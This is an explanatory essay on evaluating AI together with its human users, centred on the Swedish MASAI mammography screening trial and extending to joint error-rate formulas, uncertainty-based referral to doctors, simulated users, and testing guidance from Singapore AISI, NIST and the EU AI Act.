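European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Half of the women in the trial got this standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for the other half:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score.
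2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 percent, except for obvious false alarms.

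The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. The AI failed to score 368 scans, which were then given the standard reading but still counted towards the AI group's results. The trial therefore tested the procedure as a clinic would use it, including software failures.

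Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted the cancers that screening found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

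| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but this result is less certain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, given the work that AI might save, so the trial shows that the AI procedure was not unacceptably worse on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening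 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a 12 percent reduction, which is more than the trial established.

Some of the higher sensitivity may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Because assignment was random, both groups should have contained about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years without AI. Early treatment may have spared some of these women worse disease, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. If the remaining 65 extra cancers (76 minus 11) had all been harmless and the calculation had excluded them, sensitivity with AI would have been 76.9 percent.

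Hernström and colleagues found some reassuring signs. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and there was no rise in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What the trial left open

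A health service that wants to copy the Swedish result can copy the whole procedure. If it can afford only part of the procedure, the trial offers little guidance, because several things changed at once. To separate their effects, researchers would need other comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One radiologist or two, both without AI | The effect of dropping the second reading |
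| AI sorts the scans, and radiologists either see the scores or do not | The effect of knowing the score |
| Radiologists see the scores, with or without marks | The effect of marking suspicious areas |
| AI alone or radiologists with AI | What the radiologists add |

Each extra group of the same size would need about 50,000 more women, so a trial of every combination is unrealistic. Smaller experiments could compare the parts first, and the large trial could then test the most promising combination.

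The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, and the researchers did not run the AI on the other group's scans. Lång and colleagues' results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group give a partial idea of what it might have done:

| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with AI | 861 | 244 |
| AI alone, recalling the riskiest 1 percent | 490 | At least 136 |
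| AI alone, recalling every score of 10 | 2,875 | At least 208 |

At either cutoff, the AI alone looks worse than the radiologists with AI, because it would miss many more cancers or recall more than three times as many women. A cutoff between the two might do better. The cancer counts are minimums because the radiologists cleared many of the women whom the AI alone would have recalled, and those women had no further tests. This is the same selective labels problem that hides some of a bail judge's mistakes.

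Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did measure the AI alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI each assessed the same scans, and the radiologists could not see the AI's results. This let the researchers compare several combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. This design needs fewer participants than separate groups, but it cannot show how a radiologist's judgement changes after seeing the AI's output, which was a central part of the MASAI procedure.

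MASAI also doesn't show whether a new version of the AI would do as well. The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, and all its results are for version 1.7.0 of the software. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's scans so that researchers could run updated versions on them. That would show whether a new version gives the known cancers higher scores, but not how radiologists would respond to it. Lång and colleagues expect differences between radiologists to matter more than differences between AI systems. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, so a clinic with less experienced staff might get different results with the same software.

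### A design for other systems

The gaps in MASAI suggest that evaluators testing another human-AI system need to fix the task, the users and the procedure: which version of the AI people use, what it shows them and when, and who makes the final decision. Otherwise nobody can tell what the result applies to. The 2026 mammography review combined MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which single radiologists used AI. On average, cancer detection was 13 percent higher with AI, with a confidence interval from a 17 percent fall to a 55 percent rise. The review advises against using this average because the three studies addressed different questions.

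Evaluators should measure the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They should measure the people before they start using the AI, since using it may change their skills. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the decline.

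The joint result is more useful if evaluators separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Let a be the AI's error rate, m the share of its errors that are still wrong in the final answer, and s the share of its correct answers that people replace with wrong ones. Then:

joint error rate = a × m + (1 − a) × s

In the experiment where physicians answered dermatology questions with the literature-search system CORA, a was 12.5 percent, m was 66 percent and s was 10 percent, which gives a joint error rate of 17 percent. If an update halved CORA's errors and the physicians behaved as before, the joint error rate would fall only to 14 percent, because most of the remaining mistakes would come from physicians rejecting correct answers. Training physicians to recognise good answers could therefore help more than another improvement to the AI.

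The formula can also let evaluators run a smaller test. If an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, 1,000 ordinary cases include only about 20 of its errors, too few to measure m well. Evaluators could instead give people 200 cases where the AI is wrong and 200 where it is right, measure m and s separately, and then put the AI's real error rate into the formula. However, people who see the AI fail half the time may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work. Spreading the errors among many more correct answers would reduce this problem but lengthen the test.

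Evaluators should also report these figures for different groups. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that in MASAI, sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, was 71.1 percent with AI and 60.0 percent without. The researchers could not make the same comparison by ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely record it. Results also varied by type of cancer. The AI procedure found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, and standard reading found 40. That difference could be due to chance, but a total for all cancers would hide it.

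Where possible, evaluators should follow what happens to everyone, whatever the system decided about them. The Swedish researchers could do this because a cancer registry recorded later diagnoses even among women the radiologists had cleared. Evaluators also need to keep measuring long enough to see changes in how people use the AI. The AI procedure found 20 percent more cancers than standard reading in the first 80,000 women and 29 percent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more, although the increase could also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could later turn into overreliance.

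After an update, evaluators can first measure the AI's new error rate on stored cases, without users, and put it into the formula to get a provisional joint error rate. They should repeat the joint test, perhaps with a smaller sample, if the update changes what users see or the AI now fails on different cases. Even if neither happens, a change in how often users override the AI would suggest that the old values of m and s no longer apply.

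### What evaluators should report

Ferrario and colleagues offer a checklist of 14 items for publishing such a test. Several match the design above, and MASAI's publications cover many of them:

| Checklist item | What MASAI published |
|---|---|
| How people consult the AI and settle disagreements | A detailed description |
| Who may use the AI, and with what training | The radiologists' experience and how many scans they read each year |
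| Error rates for the people, the AI and both | The people and both, but not the AI alone |
| Extra cost of working together | Numbers of readings and meetings, but not time spent |
| Results by group | Age and breast density, but not ethnicity |
| How the organisation will handle updates | A plan to retest new versions on stored scans |

Other items cover when the AI should not be used, how it signals uncertainty, whether it predicts the right thing, and who is responsible for investigating errors. Institutions should also publish the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify a given amount of extra work, and how they chose it, so that patients and regulators can dispute the choice. Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to choose: follow an existing policy, borrow a threshold from a field such as health economics, or consult experts and the people affected.

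Ferrario and colleagues propose the checklist but do not test whether it leads to better decisions. An organisation could complete every item and still have an unreliable system. But an empty row would reveal a gap, such as the missing score for the AI alone in MASAI.

### Counting the doctor when the AI is unsure

The usual ways to assess an AI's uncertainty also leave out the person. Suppose an AI diagnoses patients when it is confident and refers the others to a doctor. A common measure counts the AI's errors only on the cases it keeps. This makes the AI look better the more cases it refers, even if the doctor then gets them wrong. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, instead count everyone's errors:

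joint error rate = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ)

Here τ is the share of patients the AI diagnoses, and R_m and R_h are the mistakes the model and the doctors make, each as a share of all patients. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows the difference. On the 700 cases where the AI is most certain, it makes 14 mistakes and a doctor would make 42. On the next 200, it makes 30 and a doctor would make 24. On the 100 where it is least certain, it makes 40 and a doctor would make 20.

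| Patients referred to the doctor | AI's error rate on the cases it keeps | Mistakes by the AI and the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 84 |
| The 100 least certain | 4.9% | 64 |
| The 300 least certain | 2.0% | 58 |
| All 1,000 | No cases left | 86 |

The common measure keeps improving as the AI refers more patients, but total mistakes are lowest when it refers 300. Beyond that point, the doctor takes over cases that the AI handles better.

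Konuk and colleagues found such a best point in real data, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries and about 14 doctors' assessments of each examination. All the combinations they tested did better than the doctors or the AI alone when the AI referred the right share of cases. On images from types of ultrasound machine absent from the AI's training data, a combination raised the F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4 percent and used 75 percent less of the doctors' time.

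The best share of cases to refer was higher in hospitals and on machines that were new to the AI, so a clinic that copied another clinic's cutoff might refer too few. The doctors had also assessed the images without knowing the AI's assessment. In a real clinic, a doctor who knew that the AI was uncertain about a case might look more carefully or lose confidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement for mammograms, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest.

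### The case for testing the model alone

MASAI took nearly five years and more than 100,000 women to test one version of one product, while a model test is quick and many organisations can reuse its results. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue for more testing in real settings, but they accept that standard tests help developers compare systems at scale and help buyers choose between them.

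Testing the parts separately also helps evaluators find the cause of a failure. Suppose a company's customer-service assistant reveals a private address. The model may have requested more data than it needed, or a filter may have failed to remove the address from the answer. Testing the whole system would show that customers saw the address, while testing the model and the filter separately would show which one to repair.

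When no person takes part in a decision, evaluators can test the AI on its own. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. Adding a specialist would have tested a combination the clinics did not plan to use. Evaluators can also test an AI agent on its own if it makes payments or changes software without approval, but they still need to give it the tools and permissions it will have at work.

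Dangerous abilities are another reason to test models alone. If a model can break into a secure computer network without help, its developer needs to know before releasing it. The average user's success matters little here, because one capable attacker could do great damage. Nobody can ethically run a trial with real attackers and victims, either. But a model that fails alone may still succeed with an expert's help, so after a reassuring result, evaluators also need to compare what people can do with and without the model, under safe conditions.

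For ordinary uses, the evidence against relying on model tests alone is strong. Sánchez reports that in the randomised trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, the model alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without. A hospital that looked only at the 92 percent would have expected a much larger benefit. Schwartz and colleagues add that developers can tune a model to a well-known test, or accidentally train it on the answers, which raises its score without improving its performance in real use. They think the biggest weakness of such tests is that they don't measure how people use and interpret the AI's output.

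Evaluators can combine tests of the model alone with tests of the whole system. A model test can rule out a product that fails on the simplest cases, and a hazard analysis such as STPA can help identify which situations to test with real users. A company whose staff use a chatbot to draft routine emails may need little more than a model test and a way to report mistakes. A screening programme that will apply one procedure to millions of people has a much better reason to pay for a trial.

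### Are simulated users a good compromise?

Simulated users could make joint tests almost as cheap as model tests. They can hold thousands of conversations overnight and repeat them with the next version of the AI. They can also take risks that evaluators could not ethically ask a real patient to take, such as following dangerous advice to the end.

Simulations are most convincing when evaluators use them to look for faults. If a simulated patient leaves out an important symptom and the chatbot never asks about it, the developer has found a real weakness, even if few patients would behave exactly that way. A good result is much less informative, because simulated users may make too few of the mistakes real people make, as they did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

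Evaluators can also simulate a joint system with recorded human answers, as Konuk and colleagues did when they combined an AI's predictions with doctors' earlier assessments. The mistakes were real, but the method assumes that the doctors would have given the same answers in the new arrangement. It therefore suits procedures where the AI and the doctor work on separate cases better than those where they influence each other. Konuk and colleagues note that many other procedures would need new data from real decisions or a reliable simulation.

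Evaluators can check a simulation before they trust it. For example, a company that has tested three chatbots with real customers could build a simulated customer from the conversations with two of the chatbots, then see how well the simulation predicts the results for the third. It should predict which customers fail as well as how many, because an average can be right by accident. A simulation that passes could still become outdated, since customers may learn new habits or start to trust a better chatbot more, so the company would need to repeat the check with some real customers from time to time.

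### What governments and public institutes ask for

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) recommends testing more than the model. In Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a system means the complete application, including the model, the documents it can search, its filters and its tools. A model might invent a historical fact in a general test, while a shop's chatbot built on the same model might invent a refund policy or process the wrong refund. The institute therefore advises evaluators to:

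- recreate the conditions of real use, including the application's memory and tools, without affecting live services
- write test cases that match the application's purpose and the ways different people might use it
- decide which failures are unacceptable however good the average result is
- test individual components when something goes wrong, and keep monitoring the application after release

Evaluators can generate some test cases artificially, but Singapore AISI wants them to compare these cases with real user records and consult experts. The institute also notes that results from testing whole applications are hard to compare because they depend so much on the setting.

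This definition of a system leaves out the person. The guidance recommends realistic users as a source of test questions, but it does not recommend measuring whether those users make better decisions with the application than without it. A chatbot could pass all of these tests even if its users misunderstood its answers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has included people in its own experiments. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the application fail, checks its safeguards. Field testing examines how people use it under fairly realistic conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.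 The three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

Trained assessors labelled the conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the labels and answers from all three levels into one set of scores. Testing at all three levels could reveal a problem that one level would miss, such as a safeguard that resists deliberate attacks but fails in ordinary conversation. But the labels and questionnaires describe only the conversation and the tester's opinion of it. Someone might enjoy using a meal planner that recommends an unsuitable diet. To find out whether the planner helped, an evaluator would also need to score people's final meal plans and compare them with plans people made without it.

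The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for models and systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Developers of high-risk systems must make them appropriately accurate and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

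These oversight duties come closest to treating the person and the AI as one system, but the Act does not set an error rate that the two must meet together. A developer can show that an override button works without showing that people press it at the right time. In the bail studies, every judge could override the algorithm, but most judges in one city did worse than it did.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the duties would have begun. The main dates are now:

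| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with full enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm DLA Piper lists employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice among the areas where the December 2027 date applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the chapter of the Act containing the human-oversight duties. In December 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its rules on testing powerful models, but an employer that screens applicants with AI has another year before the Act requires it to assign trained people to oversee the system.

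Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because companies could then focus on beating two weak scores instead of making the whole process reliable. They would rather regulators require monitoring, incident reports, records of updates, and new tests when something important changes. Small or fragile gains should lead to tighter limits on where people may use the AI.
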